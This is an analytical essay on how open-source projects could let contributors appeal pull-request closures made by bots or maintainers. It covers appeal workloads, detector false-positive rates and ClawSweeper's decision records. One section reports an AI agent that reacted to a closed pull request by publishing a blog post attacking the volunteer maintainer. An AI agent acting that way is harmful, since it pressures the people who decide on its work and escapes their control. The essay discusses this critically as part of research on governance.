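| 4.1% | about 20 | about 5 |
| 10% | 50 | 12.5 |
| 50% | 250 | about 62 |
| 100% | 500 | 125 |

The first row uses the rate at which Raskin and colleagues saw contributors protest when maintainers treated their work as slop. At that rate, appeals would take about five hours a month, or one hour each for a team of five. But most of those contributors had no advertised way to appeal, so a visible link would probably raise the rate. Even a 10% rate is manageable for a large team, though not for someone maintaining a project alone in the evenings.

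The third row shows what might happen if AI agents appealed half of all closures. The protest rate is low partly because complaining takes a person some effort, but an agent can write an objection to every closure with almost no effort. Answering 250 appeals would take more than a week and a half of full-time work every month. Unlimited appeals could therefore recreate the problem that led the project to install the bot.

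A project needs enough time to hear all its appeals, and enough of them must succeed to justify that time. If each appeal takes 15 minutes and one in ten reveals a real mistake, the project spends two and a half hours for each pull request it rescues, whether it hears 20 appeals or 250. If only one in fifty does, it spends twelve and a half hours, and most maintainers could write the change themselves in that time. A project that records the outcomes of its appeals would know after a few months which of these rates is closer to its own.

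### Four ways to limit appeals

A limit of one appeal per decision stops people from arguing indefinitely, but if agents appealed every closure once, the project would still face the 125 hours in the last row of the table. Limiting each account to one pending appeal would help more, much as GitHub's cap already limits open pull requests. If 25 accounts had sent the 250 appeals, only 25 would be pending at any time. An operator could get around this by opening more accounts, though new accounts are fairly easy to spot.

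Deadlines are the least useful defence against agents. An agent can appeal within minutes, while a person may be travelling or may need a week to understand what went wrong, so a short deadline mostly excludes people. A deadline is still useful because the project's code keeps changing, and after a few months a closed request may no longer fit it. Thirty days would spare maintainers from reconstructing old decisions and give most contributors enough time to appeal. A deadline makes less sense for a ban, which keeps affecting the contributor for as long as it lasts.

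Requiring evidence helps most, especially where software can check it. Baltes and colleagues suggest running a bug fix's regression test on the code from before the fix, where it should fail. A project could require such a test with every appeal about a bug fix and automatically reject appeals whose tests pass on the old code. If this removed four fifths of the 250 agent appeals, the remaining 50 would take 12.5 hours to review, but they would at least concern real bugs.

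However, a test can't disprove a charge of using AI, and neither could the screenshot that Refined GitHub requested. Baltes and colleagues point out that nobody can verify whether contributors have disclosed all their AI use, and it is even harder for contributors to prove that they used none. A project that closes pull requests because they look AI-generated should therefore let people appeal by showing that they understand the change.

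The last limit is to require a named human who takes responsibility for the appeal. Before reviewing AI-written code, 41.8% of respondents in the survey by Rahman and colleagues wanted evidence that a known person would maintain it. Names are easy to invent, but checking identity documents would exclude the many good contributors who use pseudonyms. The requirement is useful if it means that a person will answer a follow-up question. A maintainer who has doubts could ask for a short walkthrough. Walkthroughs take both sides some time, so Baltes and colleagues would normally reserve them for first-time contributors and those whose earlier work contained errors or unexplained changes.

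### Which decisions deserve one

Some decisions need less than fifteen minutes, and others need far more. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court set out a constitutional test for how much procedure a decision deserves. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without first holding a hearing. The Court allowed this, partly because Eldridge could object in writing beforehand and have a full hearing afterwards, with back payments if he won.

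The Court weighed three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much extra procedure would reduce it; and the government's interest, including the burden of the extra procedure. The test legally binds governments, not volunteer projects, but maintainers can weigh the same factors. Very roughly, an appeal is worth hearing when the harm of a mistake, multiplied by the chance that the appeal will correct one, exceeds the burden of hearing it.

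A closed typo fix does not justify a formal appeal. The contributor may have spent ten minutes on it, so a 15-minute appeal would take more time than it restored, even if it were certain to correct a mistake. It is enough for a maintainer who sees the contributor's comment to check the line and reopen the request. If the same fault closes a hundred typo fixes, the project should repair the bot and have a script reopen them all, which takes far less time than a hundred appeals.

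A closed security report is harder, because most of the people at risk are not party to the dispute. The reporter may lose some credit or a reward, but if the report was right, every user of the software remains exposed. The third factor, which usually weighs against extra procedure in government, favours it here because the project itself has an interest in safe software. The risk of a mistake can also change quickly. Baltes and colleagues recount how curl, a widely used data transfer tool, ended its bug bounty programme in January 2026 because unfounded AI-generated reports were taking up too much time. By October its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, reported that invented vulnerabilities had largely disappeared, while accurate reports kept arriving in large numbers and were often repetitive and hundreds of lines long. A filter that closed long reports written in an AI's style might have been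 mostly right in January, but by October it would have closed many real findings.

Such a project should hear appeals about security reports quickly and in private, since a public appeal could reveal the flaw to attackers. It can limit the work by requiring a test case that reproduces the problem. It should also take a second look at a report closed as a duplicate if the reporter can show that it has a different cause, since different bugs can produce similar symptoms. Closing repeats is still sensible on the Linux kernel's security list, where different people ran the same AI tools and reported the same bugs. Linus Torvalds said this had made the list almost unmanageable.

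An account ban blocks all of a person's future contributions, and it can have consequences beyond the project. Matplotlib warns that it may ban users and report them to GitHub for irresponsible use of AI that harms the project or its community. The risk of a mistake is considerable when the ban rests on a guess about who wrote the code. Bans are also much rarer than closures, so hearing appeals against them takes less work. A project facing a flood of spam can reasonably ban first and hear the appeal afterwards, as the government did when it stopped Eldridge's benefits. But the project has no equivalent of back payments for someone it wrongly shuts out for three months, so it should answer appeals soon. It also has to accept them through a channel that banned users can still use.

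Losing commit rights, which allow someone to change the project's code directly, usually harms a person most. They may have spent years earning those rights, and their job may depend on them. Baltes and colleagues would let maintainers revoke merge rights for repeated violations, such as deliberately misrepresenting AI use, but only if the contributing guide lists the violation and only as part of a graduated series of responses that starts with returning an incomplete contribution. The project should hear the person before it decides, because their explanation matters in judging whether they deliberately misled it, and such cases are rare enough that it can spend even several hours discussing one. If the person's account may have been hacked, the project should suspend the rights at once and talk to the owner afterwards. A script that removes rights from inactive accounts needs a much simpler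 appeal process, provided that owners can get their rights back by asking.

This ranking is hard to reconcile with the argument about newcomers. The test favours people who have something to lose, and a newcomer with a small fix has very little. But the first closure may be a newcomer's only contact with the project, and because the test adds up losses case by case, it gives no weight to contributors who never return. Individual appeals are a poor remedy for this. Newcomers would probably gain more from spot checks on the bot and a closing message that explains what went wrong. Both help everyone whose request the bot closes, including people who would never appeal.

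### Whether an AI agent can appeal

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun opened a pull request that made a small speed improvement to Matplotlib. The agent used the account crabby-rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, an open source tool for personal AI agents. A volunteer maintainer closed the request. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project required a human in the loop for new code and had set this task aside for beginners. Shambaugh had spent more time writing up the task than it would have taken to make the change.

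The agent responded with a link to a blog post that accused Shambaugh of gatekeeping. Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI, quotes the comment that came with it: "Judge the code, not the coder." The agent later posted an apology. When the post went viral, about a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side.

The operator came forward anonymously six days later and said the agent had been a kind of social experiment. The operator reported giving it very little guidance, often telling it to answer comments itself, and not reading the post before it appeared. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted on its own at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human wrote it while posing as an AI at 5%. Willison also thought an OpenClaw agent might do this unprompted, but noted that an operator could easily prompt such behaviour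 while staying in full control.

A person made the decision here, so the dispute was not over an automated decision. But it shows how an agent's objection can resemble an appeal and still fail as one. The agent objected that the rule was wrong because it was based on the author instead of the code, and it addressed someone who could have changed the outcome. But it put public pressure on that person instead of asking for a review. In a reply on the pull request, Shambaugh said that a comment asking for an explanation would have been an appropriate first step, and that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for its conduct.

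The maintainers discussed the change further and concluded that the speed gain was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to justify it. They would have refused the same code from a human. A beginner who had taken up the task in good faith could fairly have complained about being invited to do it, but would not have been entitled to a merge.

One reason to hear agents' appeals is that they can identify real mistakes. If an agent notices that a bot has overlooked valid test results, the project loses something by ignoring it. However, the reasons for owing anyone an appeal mostly don't apply to an agent. It has not given up a weekend relying on the rules, and it will not become a maintainer if the project treats it well. It can also appeal with almost no effort, which is how five hours a month becomes 62. The 15-minute estimate leaves out the time and distress of dealing with a public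 attack.

Some projects already exclude agents from the discussions where an appeal would take place. Matplotlib's current guide, which may be newer than the February dispute, prohibits bots and agents from interacting directly with the project, including by commenting. NumPy, another widely used Python library, forbids autonomous pull requests in its *AI Policy* and tells contributors not to let AI speak for them except for translation or grammar. The Carpentries' *Generative AI Contributions Policy* also bars contributions from agents. But the organisation, which teaches coding and data skills, gives its maintainers a standard reply to suspected violations that they can use to request changes, clarification or human review, so a person can still take over.

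The best arrangement is probably to let the operator appeal and to treat anything the agent sends as a bug report, which maintainers can act on if it is useful but don't have to answer. The operator should be allowed to use AI to translate or tidy the appeal, but should know the change well enough to answer a maintainer's question about it. The person behind MJ Rathbun, who let the agent answer comments itself, might have struggled to do that. An operator who understands the change has much the same claim to an appeal as any other contributor, but a project that bans autonomous submissions has no reason to reopen one it correctly identified.

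The rule needs an exception for people mistaken for agents. If a project ignores every appeal from accounts that its filter has labelled as bots, a wrongly labelled human can never get the label removed. When the dispute is about whether the contributor is human, the project should hear the appeal as if a human had sent it. A short conversation about the code will often settle the question.

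## Which reasons can be contested

A contributor who appeals has to say what was wrong with the decision, and some reasons are much easier to dispute than others. A reason is contestable only if somebody could show with evidence that it is false. Anyone can check whether a build fails by running it, but a contributor has no similar way to check the claim that a request looks AI-generated. Many of the reasons projects give for refusing suspected AI submissions can't be disproved with evidence, and some projects give no reason.

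### Four grounds and the evidence for each

The simplest appeals are against decisions based on a false claim about the request, such as that its tests fail or that someone else has already sent the same change. The evidence is usually a link to a test log, the supposed duplicate or the line the bot missed. Contesting a duplicate finding takes a little more work because two requests can cite the same issue but fix different parts of it, so the contributor has to point out what the other request leaves undone.

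When a bot or maintainer misapplies a rule, the facts are right but the rule doesn't cover them. The contributor then needs the wording of the rule that applied when they submitted the change, which can be hard to find because policies change. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 files devoted to AI policy, 84 of them created in 2026, and found that projects had already revised 51% of the 92. Misapplication is easy to argue when the rule is precise. Godot's policy treats a change of under 15 lines as trivial unless somebody shows otherwise, so a contributor accused of hiding AI's part in a "substantial" piece of code can point to the line count.

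The third ground is that the project did not follow its own procedure. Vitest, a tool for testing JavaScript code, labels requests "maybe automated" if they seem to come from an agent with no human involved, and closes them after three days unless a person responds. If Vitest closes a request on the second day, or after the contributor has replied, the contributor can prove the error from the timestamps. Because this doesn't show whether the change was any good, the contributor can only ask for the step that the project left out.

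Finally, a contributor can accept that the bot applied the rule correctly but argue that the rule is unsound. One closed request is seldom enough to show this, since every filter closes some good work. The argument needs evidence from many cases, such as a sample of past closures that shows how many the maintainers would have wanted to keep. Because contributors rarely have that information and projects usually do, it seems fair to ask the contributor only for a plausible pattern and have the project check it. A successful challenge changes the rule for everyone, but the project may reasonably leave the original request closed if people could have known the rule beforehand.

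### Reasons that nobody could disprove

Whether a contributor can contest a closure can depend on the policy's wording, as two policies quoted by Hora and colleagues show. The database project rqlite lets its maintainers close, without comment, any request that "appears to be" AI slop. That describes a maintainer's impression, which no evidence from the contributor can refute. Apache Flink, a stream-processing system, also closes requests that look AI-generated, but its policy lists the signs, including tests that do not exercise the change. A contributor can disprove that charge by deliberately breaking the new code and showing that the tests then fail.

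The project behind Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages, threatens a permanent ban for bot-like behaviour such as automated mass pull requests, whether or not a human owns the account. This is harsh, but easier to contest than an accusation of being a bot, because the project and the contributor can both count the pull requests.

Maintainers may object that precise reasons show spammers what to avoid. This is a real problem for signals such as account age, since a spammer can wait or buy an old account. It is a much smaller problem for rules about the work. A spammer who satisfies Flink's rule by writing tests that exercise the change has done part of what the project wanted.

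Some reasons are legitimate even though they can't be false. A maintainer who writes "we don't want this feature" is reporting a choice that belongs to the project, and the contributor knows to stop. Problems arise when a maintainer presents a preference or a suspicion as a finding about the code. A contributor who is told that an unwanted feature is "low quality" may spend more time improving it.

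### What maintainers wrote on 1,786 flagged requests

The slop study by Raskin and colleagues is the most detailed record of the reasons projects give. The researchers searched 10,000 popular, mature and actively maintained GitHub repositories for pull requests with words such as "slop" or "ai spam" in the title or a label, because maintainers often rename or label the requests they reject. The search ran to the end of July 2026 and returned 1,959 requests. One researcher read them all and removed 173 false matches, such as those where "slop" meant something else, leaving 1,786.

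These came from only 76 repositories. Other projects may have had no slop or closed it without using any of the search terms, so the researchers treat their total as a minimum. Because the search relied on those terms, somebody had already called nearly every request in the sample slop. The study can therefore show how people justify such decisions, but not how often the decisions are wrong.

Seven requests disappeared from GitHub before the researchers could annotate them. One researcher annotated the remaining 1,779 and two others each checked half, with near-perfect agreement on questions such as who had closed a request. They then sorted the stated reasons into 24 codes, working independently before settling their differences in discussion. A request could receive several codes.

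Projects merged 11 of the requests and closed 97.9% without merging them, half of those within about six and a half hours. Most of these decisions were not automated. Maintainers flagged 97.5% of the requests. Of the closed requests, maintainers closed 90.0%, bots closed 5.9%, and the authors closed 4.1%. Bots were involved in 119 cases.

The median flagged pull request changed two files in a single commit, the same as in the large sample of pull requests from before AI coding tools that Raskin and colleagues used for comparison. Two thirds of the flagged requests linked to an issue. A size limit or a required link would therefore let much of the slop through, and a challenge to an unsound rule needs this kind of evidence.

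The study orders its codes from concrete to abstract. The table below regroups them by what a contributor would need in order to show that the reason was false.

| Evidence needed | Reasons | By maintainers | By bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A log, link, date or document | Failed build; duplicate; issue already fixed; superseded; no proof of testing; breach of contribution guidelines; issue assigned to someone else; an AI's signature; author stopped replying | 345 | 90 |
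| An argument about the code or the project | Incorrect fix; fault that never occurs; inconsistent or senseless changes; poor quality; wrong size; trivial or pointless change; possible malice | 454 | 4 |
| Evidence about the contributor or the use of AI | Breach of AI policy; author's profile; misuse of the repository; objection to AI on principle; "looks AI to me" | 362 | 66 |
| None would help | No reason given | 439 | 0 |

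The first group includes 42 failed builds and 76 duplicates from maintainers. It also includes most of the bots' reasons, chiefly because bots are good at detecting when a contributor hasn't followed the description template.

Reasons in the second group are harder to settle, though many contain a factual claim. If a maintainer thinks a change fixes a fault that never occurs, the contributor can supply an input that triggers the fault. If the maintainer objects that the change edits abandoned code, the contributor can show where the project still uses it. In the largest category in this group, with 122 requests, the change made no sense to the maintainer, who pointed to a specific part, so the contributor at least knows which part to explain.

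Contributors have the most trouble contesting reasons in the third group. A breach of AI policy can be something checkable, such as a missing disclosure, or an allegation that the contributor used AI where the project forbids it. Closures based on an author's profile usually rest on true facts, such as a new account, so the contributor can only argue that the rule is unsound. Maintainers gave the reason "looks AI to me" 117 times, and bots gave it 54 times. A contributor can ask a maintainer what looked wrong, but a bot that posts a fixed message can't explain its decision any further.

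Maintainers gave no reason for 439 of the 1,779 annotated requests. That is about a quarter, not most of them as the study's abstract reports, although "Unspecified" is the most frequent code. Two very busy projects account for 339 of these unexplained cases and supplied about 42% of the data: Transformers, with 454 requests, and Click, a Python library for building command-line programs, with 291. In the other 74 repositories, maintainers gave no reason for about one request in ten. The count of unexplained cases may also be too high, because the researchers read only the comments on the request itself and would have missed an explanation given elsewhere.

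### Why few protests do not mean few errors

The 4.1% protest rate, about 73 requests, is weak evidence that maintainers had not mistaken beginners' work for slop, though Raskin and colleagues find it partly reassuring. The share of wrong flags can't be calculated from the protests without knowing who protests. If every wrongly flagged author protested and nobody else did, 4.1% of the flags would be wrong. If only one in five wrongly flagged authors protested, and still nobody else did, about 20% would be wrong. People whose requests were bad protest too, so the true figure could also be below 4.1%.

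People with a valid complaint may well stay silent. Someone who received no reason has nothing specific to dispute, and someone who let an agent submit the change may never have seen that it was closed. Others stop contributing. *On the impact of pull request decisions on future contributions* (2018) found that fewer contributors sent another pull request after a rejection than after an acceptance. That finding predates AI agents, and some of those who left had probably sent poor work.

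### Agent-written requests closed without explanation

Studies of requests written by AI agents found higher shares of unexplained refusals. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 requests made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Projects merged 83.8% of them. Of the 92 they did not merge, 59 (64.1%) had no comments explaining why.

Four later studies drew on a single public dataset of agents' requests, so their samples may overlap and their agreement counts for less than it seems to:

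- Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, found no clear reason for 151 of 306 rejected bug fixes (49.3%).
- Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, found no feedback on 38.8% of 219 rejected requests that concerned security.
- Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, examined 600 rejected requests and found that 228 (38%) had closed without any meaningful human interaction.
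- Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, could not find a reason for 33.1% of 353 rejections, even though they had left out requests that only bots had reviewed.

These figures probably overstate how often projects rejected contributors without explanation. The studies count any request closed without a merge as rejected, which can include requests that contributors withdrew themselves. Watanabe and colleagues found that people had opened 5.4% of the rejected requests just to run the automated tests, and those requests need no explanation. Still, a closure is weak evidence about the quality of the code. Peralta and colleagues found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7% of rejections, while another 31.2% had causes such as duplication or inactivity.

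Contributors often cannot contest a closure for inactivity. In the sample of Abujadallah and colleagues, bots closed 17.3% of the bug fixes because nothing had happened for a set period, in one case seven days. A contributor can check the dates but will usually find them correct. If the request was waiting for a maintainer, the project caused the delay, and the contributor can argue only that the rule should not count that time.

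Unexplained refusals predate AI coding agents. In the *Summary Analysis of the 2017 GitHub Open Source Survey* (2017), 31.93% of those who answered the question had seen a project reject something without explanation, and 79.21% had seen a lack of response. These percentages include anyone who had ever seen this happen, so they can't show whether it has become more common.

Rabbi and colleagues suggest that busy reviewers could attach a one-word tag such as "risk", "test" or "design". This would take seconds. A contributor who sees "test" knows where to look, though one who sees "design" would still have to guess. A tag works best with a pointer, such as "duplicate" followed by the number of the other request.

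### When a detector makes the accusation

A project may use a detector to catch undisclosed AI use, but a detector's error rates are easy to misread. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the requests that break a rule and 5% of those that comply. If 300 of 1,000 requests break the rule, it flags 270 of them and 35 of the 700 compliant ones, so 35 of its 305 flags, or 11.5%, are wrong.

Now suppose that only 50 of the 1,000 break the rule. The detector flags 45 of them and, on average, 47.5 of the 950 compliant ones, so about 51% of its flags are wrong. In general, if *v* is the share of requests that break the rule, *c* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of compliant requests that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are wrong is:

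*f(1 − v) / [f(1 − v) + cv]*

The same detector has slightly higher overall accuracy in the second case (94.8% against 93.5%), because most requests comply and it correctly leaves most of those alone. Maintainers who hear "95% accurate" could easily assume that an accused contributor is almost certainly guilty, when the odds in the second case are about even.

The share of flags that are wrong can also change even if the detector stays the same. If a cap on open requests drives most spammers away, violations might fall from 300 to 50 in every 1,000, and a filter that had been wrong about one flagged contributor in nine would then be wrong about one in two. Similarly, within a project, flags on long-standing contributors who rarely break the rules are more likely to be mistakes than flags on a burst of requests from new accounts.

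Real detectors can be set to flag fewer contributors, but then they miss more violations. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, tested a detector that looks for AI-written passages within a file of code. When set to flag 1% of human-written files, it caught 48.4% of the files that contained AI-written code, averaged over six kinds of test. Six older statistical methods caught less than 1% at the same setting, which is no better than flagging files at random. If each request contained one file, about 5% of the newer detector's flags would be wrong when 300 of 1,000 requests were violations, and about 28% when 50 were.

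Many requests contain more than one file, which raises the risk of a false flag. If a project flagged a request whenever any of its files triggered the detector, and the errors were independent, a 1% error rate per file would give an honest request with 15 files a 14% chance of being flagged (1 − 0.99^15). The real figure is probably lower, because one person's files tend to resemble each other, but a large honest contribution is still more likely to be flagged than a small one.

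Even a correct result may not support the accusation. This kind of detector looks for AI involvement, but 83.3% of the policies that Hora and colleagues studied permit or encourage AI in code contributions. These policies usually forbid using AI without disclosing it or without understanding the result. A contributor who disclosed their AI use and can explain the change can therefore fully answer the accusation, even if the flag is accurate.

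Other detectors barely depend on the code. *AgenTag* (2026) describes a method that detects agents' work from how a request describes the change, and it still performs well after signatures and tool names are removed. Someone hiding an agent could make the method less effective by telling the agent to write plainly. Someone who writes the code by hand and has AI tidy the English might well be flagged, although some projects explicitly allow that use of AI. Showing how they wrote the code would not explain the flag, which came from the description.

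A detector's score can justify a question to the contributor, but it can't settle the appeal that follows.

### Rules with more than one reading

Rules about plain facts can also go wrong when the people who wrote them did not foresee a case. The Bioinformatics Open Source Conference, a yearly meeting run by volunteers, found this when it tried to automate part of its reviewing. *AI-assisted pre-review of open-source software submissions* (Ohta, Harris and Carbon, 2026) describes how an AI agent checked 60 submissions against the conference's criteria, including whether the code was available, had an open licence and was actively maintained. The reviewers received the results as advice and made every decision themselves.

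The organisers first tried the agent on submissions from past years. Wherever it disagreed with the human reviewers, they found a gap in the criteria. A project that several people had built in a short burst and then left alone fit no level of "Active". A working link could count as "Available" even if it led to a huge repository in which nobody could identify the project. A project that had come back under another name passed the check for "Fresh", meaning new to the conference. The organisers rewrote the instructions to deal with each case.

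The organisers still missed some problems in the wording of their criteria. Some submissions declared an open licence, but their repositories contained no licence file. Under the criteria, a valid licence with a missing file earned a middling score, and a project with no licence earned a failing one. The agent gave these submissions the failing score, though the organisers had intended the middling one. They blame their own wording more than the model, and note that a person could have made the same mistake. If the agent had been able to reject submissions, these submitters could have appealed on the ground that it had misapplied the rule, and quoted the criteria in support. Submitters whose project fitted no level of "Active" would have had to challenge the rule itself.

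A build can fail for reasons other than faulty code, so a contributor can contest even this seemingly clear reason for rejection. The agent tried to build 44 submissions and recorded five failures, but only one of those had a fault in the code. Two had dead links, and two contained code that nobody had packaged for building. Another 18 received a warning because the test environment lacked something they needed, such as a graphics processor or a paid licence, although the code looked healthy. A bot that closed all 23 would have been right about broken code in only one case. A contributor therefore needs to know why the build failed.

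Human reviewers could correct such results because they saw them before deciding. Of the 15 who used the results and answered a survey, nine always double-checked them, and two noticed minor errors. The test was small, with one run of 60 submissions. If a project's bot closes requests outright, no person checks the result until a contributor appeals.

When a rule fairly supports two readings, the contributor should get the benefit of the doubt, because the project chose the words and only the project can change them. Godot's policy, for example, describes changes of 15 lines or less as generally trivial, then presumes that anything under 15 lines is trivial, so a change of exactly 15 lines fits the first sentence but not the second. A contributor with a 15-line fix should get the more favorable reading, and the maintainers should then correct the wording. Maintainers may worry that people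 will use AI to search policies for loopholes, which could take up some of their time, but they can still refuse a change on its merits.

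## The record an appeal needs

A contributor can have a good ground of appeal and still lose because nobody can reconstruct what happened. A few weeks after a closure, the contributor may have pushed new commits, the project's code will have changed, and a maintainer may have rewritten the rule. A decision record is the stored account of what a project decided, on what input, under which rule, using which system and on whose authority. It lets the appeal reviewer (the person who decides the appeal) examine the decision as it stood when it took effect.

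### What the reviewer has to check

To check a factual claim, the reviewer needs the exact version of the change and the exact version of the project that the system compared it with. Git, the version-control software that GitHub uses, gives every saved state of the code its own identifier, so two identifiers are enough to specify both versions. The record should also include the description as it read at the time, because contributors can edit a description after a bot has read it. It should also contain the evidence for the decision, such as the log of the failed test, the relevant lines of code or the number of the supposed duplicate.

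If the contributor claims that the system misapplied a rule, the reviewer needs the rule's wording at the time of the decision. Hora and colleagues found that projects revise these policies often, so a link to the current policy isn't enough.

To judge a claim about procedure, the reviewer needs to know what the system did and when, including any warning, assessment and closure. The reviewer also needs to know who authorised the system to act. A bot that a maintainer set up to apply labels might start closing requests after a careless change to its settings, and those closures would exceed its authority even if every one was accurate.

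GitHub's pages often leave out these details. Of the 119 cases in which Raskin and colleagues found a bot at work, about 83 involved GitHub Actions, the service that runs projects' own scripts. A contributor who sees that name can tell that software acted, but not which script or rule was involved. GitHub did not show who had closed another nine requests.

When a language model made the assessment, the record needs the model's exact version, its settings, the full instructions it received, any confidence score and the threshold for action. The score lets the reviewer check whether the system kept to its own threshold, but a score of 0.94 does not mean a 94% chance of being right unless the project has compared past scores with outcomes. A few hundred stored scores would show whether closures with high scores were more often correct, which is useful evidence for a challenge to the rule itself.

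### What the contributor needs to see

Contributors can appeal with much less than the full record. For example, they don't need the model's instructions to show that a test reported as missing is on line 40. They need to know which version of their contribution the system judged, the wording of the rule it applied, what it found and where the evidence is, whether a person reviewed the decision, and where and by when they can appeal. All of this fits in a short closing comment.

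The reviewer can also keep private the name of the person who authorised the bot. The contributor only needs an address that somebody answers. A maintainer might not want their name on every automated refusal, given Shambaugh's experience with the agent that published an attack on him.

A project can fairly withhold part of the record from a contributor only if the reviewer sees the whole record and relies only on points the contributor has had a chance to answer. For example, if an account's age caused a flag, the project should tell the contributor so, even if it keeps the exact cut-off secret.

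### ClawSweeper's rules and reports

ClawSweeper is a good test of these requirements because its documentation is unusually detailed. It uses Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to review issues and pull requests for OpenClaw, the personal-agent tool on which MJ Rathbun ran. It closes some of them without asking a maintainer. Machine Heart's *AI‑Powered Bot ClawSweeper Closes 4,000 OpenClaw Issues in One Day* describes a backlog of roughly 5,000 issues and more than 4,000 pull requests. Checking that day's 4,000 closures by hand, at 15 minutes each, would have taken 1,000 hours. No maintainer will remember an individual case from such a day, so an appeal must rely on what the bot stored.

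The bot's README (the introductory document that comes with its code), OpenClaw's *clawsweeper*, permits ten reasons for closing:

- Three concern the code: the main branch already contains the change, the reported fault does not occur there, or another issue or request duplicates or supersedes this one.
- Two concern where the work belongs: in ClawHub, OpenClaw's catalogue of add-ons, or somewhere else outside this repository.
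- Two concern quality: the item is too incoherent to act on, or the pull request consists mostly of unrelated or unmergeable changes.
- Three concern time: an issue is over 60 days old with too little data to verify, a low-rated outside pull request has sat idle for 14 days without the proof that the project asked for, or an outside pull request has been abandoned for 30 days.

A contributor can check most of these grounds for closure. The rule on duplicates is especially good, because the bot must not close a pull request in favour of one that the project has closed unmerged or cannot merge cleanly. A finding that a pull request is "incoherent" is much harder to disprove.

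The list of close reasons has also changed. *Why ClawSweeper stays conservative*, an independent account of an early version, gives only five. OpenClaw's later additions include a rule to propose closing, before a model reads it, any pull request with more than 50,000 changed lines. A stored close reason is therefore incomplete without the version of the rules that applied. A reviewer could probably recover the version by matching the date of the decision to the history of the bot's public code, but that takes time and assumes that the live system was running the latest public code.

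Contributors also need to know which bot acted. OpenClaw's *Pull request review flow*, a guide for contributors, describes two systems besides ClawSweeper that close pull requests. Barnacle applies fixed rules, such as a limit of 20 open pull requests per author. A separate script marks unassigned pull requests as stale after 14 days without activity and closes them seven days later. Someone whose pull request is closed after 21 idle days might complain that ClawSweeper broke its 30-day rule, when the stale script had closed it correctly.

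ClawSweeper writes a report on each item it reviews. *How ClawSweeper reviews OpenClaw issues*, from the same independent site, lists the fields in the early version, including the author, the labels, the time of the review, the identifier of the main branch, the decision, the close reason, the confidence and the action taken. The report also has a summary with evidence, open questions and a hash of the item, a short fingerprint that changes if the item does. These fields cover most of what a reviewer has to check, but the list doesn't include the version of the rules or instructions, or who authorised the closure. Newer reports may fill some of these gaps, since the current README mentions "runtime metadata" without saying what it contains.

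In *fix*, a pull request to ClawHub, vyctorbrzezowski (2026) proposed hiding the packages of banned users. ClawSweeper's public review comment identified the commit it had read and the state of the main branch, and cited files by line number, so anyone who disagreed could have read the same code. The comment also gave the model (gpt-5.5), its reasoning setting and the time.

The comment is less useful as a history, because ClawSweeper edits it in place at every review, and this request had several. On 18 May the request's rating fell from "good normal" to "not merge-ready", and by 21 May it had risen again. The contributor replaced the branch's commits five times in six days, so the changes in rating may have been justified, but the visible comment explains only the latest one. A reader might find the earlier explanations in the previous versions of the comment, which GitHub keeps behind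 a menu.

Full reports have become harder to find. In May, OpenClaw's *ClawSweeper Dashboard* (2026) linked to a report on GitHub for each recently closed item it listed. OpenClaw has since moved the reports to storage at Cloudflare, a hosting company, and the README does not explain how a contributor would open one there.

The dashboard also shows that an archive may preserve little about closures by people. It counted 15,595 archived records on 1 May. Of the 15 recent closures it displayed, all from ClawHub, three had the reason "implemented_on_main", one had "none", and 11 had "closed externally after review", meaning that ClawSweeper had not closed them. Five of those 11 were complaints that an add-on had been wrongly flagged, and one had "[Appeal]" in its title, but the listed reason didn't show whether the appeal had succeeded.

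### The model, the script and the people they exempt

ClawSweeper assesses items and closes them in separate steps. Codex reads the code without credentials to change anything on GitHub, and fills in a structured decision. A conventional script then fetches the item again, compares its hash with the stored one, and checks the labels, the author and the permitted reasons. If anything other than the bot's own comment has changed since the review, the script leaves the item open.

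The separation is useful in an appeal because the record can show whether the model or the script failed. On the May dashboard, the model's decision on one pull request was "close", and the script had refused it as invalid. If the script had closed the request anyway, the contributor could have pointed to a fault in the script without arguing about the code. But the script mostly checks whether a decision is permitted and still current. If the model misreads a function and nobody touches the request afterwards, the hash will match and the script will close the request.

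In the early version, maintainers could inspect proposed closures before a later run applied them. The script now runs every 15 minutes, and closures for three of the reasons can take effect right after a review, so maintainers would have little time to step in.

The record is weakest on who authorized the bot to act. Under OpenClaw's operating instructions for the bot, also titled *clawsweeper*, operators need explicit authority to change the settings that let it act, and must first note their original state. This is close to what a reviewer needs, but the instructions do not require a link from each closure to the person who gave that authority.

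Project members get more protection than outsiders. The early version of the bot never closed items written by the repository's owner, members or collaborators, since a maintainer's issue might be a reminder or a placeholder that only looks stale. The bot may now close their items, but only if it verifies that the main branch already contains the change. This is sensible, but it means that maintainers seldom see their own work wrongly closed and must learn about most errors from outsiders. To check the exemption, a reviewer needs to know the author's role in the project on the day of the decision, because people join and leave. The early list of fields includes the author but not their role.

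A contributor who disagrees with ClawSweeper can comment "@clawsweeper re-review" on their own pull request. According to the operating instructions, the bot ignores contributors' comments, but the contributor guide allows this one, and the bot accepted it from vyctorbrzezowski. This is still not an appeal, because the same system does the second review. The command also works only while the item is open, and GitHub does not normally let an author without write access reopen an item that somebody else closed. OpenClaw also asks contributors to use the command only after updating something, which a contributor whose code was already correct has no reason to do.

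Only maintainers can use the "explain" command, which summarises the current result, or "stop", which ends automatic handling and labels the item for human review. The guide directs contributors to a Discord channel for problems that are hard to settle on GitHub. It does not mention contesting a closure, though a maintainer on Discord might well reopen a wrongly closed request.

### A model record

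Suppose that Larkspur, a fictional calendar library, uses a bot to close pull requests whose fix is already in its main branch. The bot closes pull request 412 and stores this record:

| Field | Entry | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Change judged | Pull request 412 at commit 8c41f2e, with a copy of the changed lines and the description | Both |
| Code compared | Main branch at commit d07b93a | Both |
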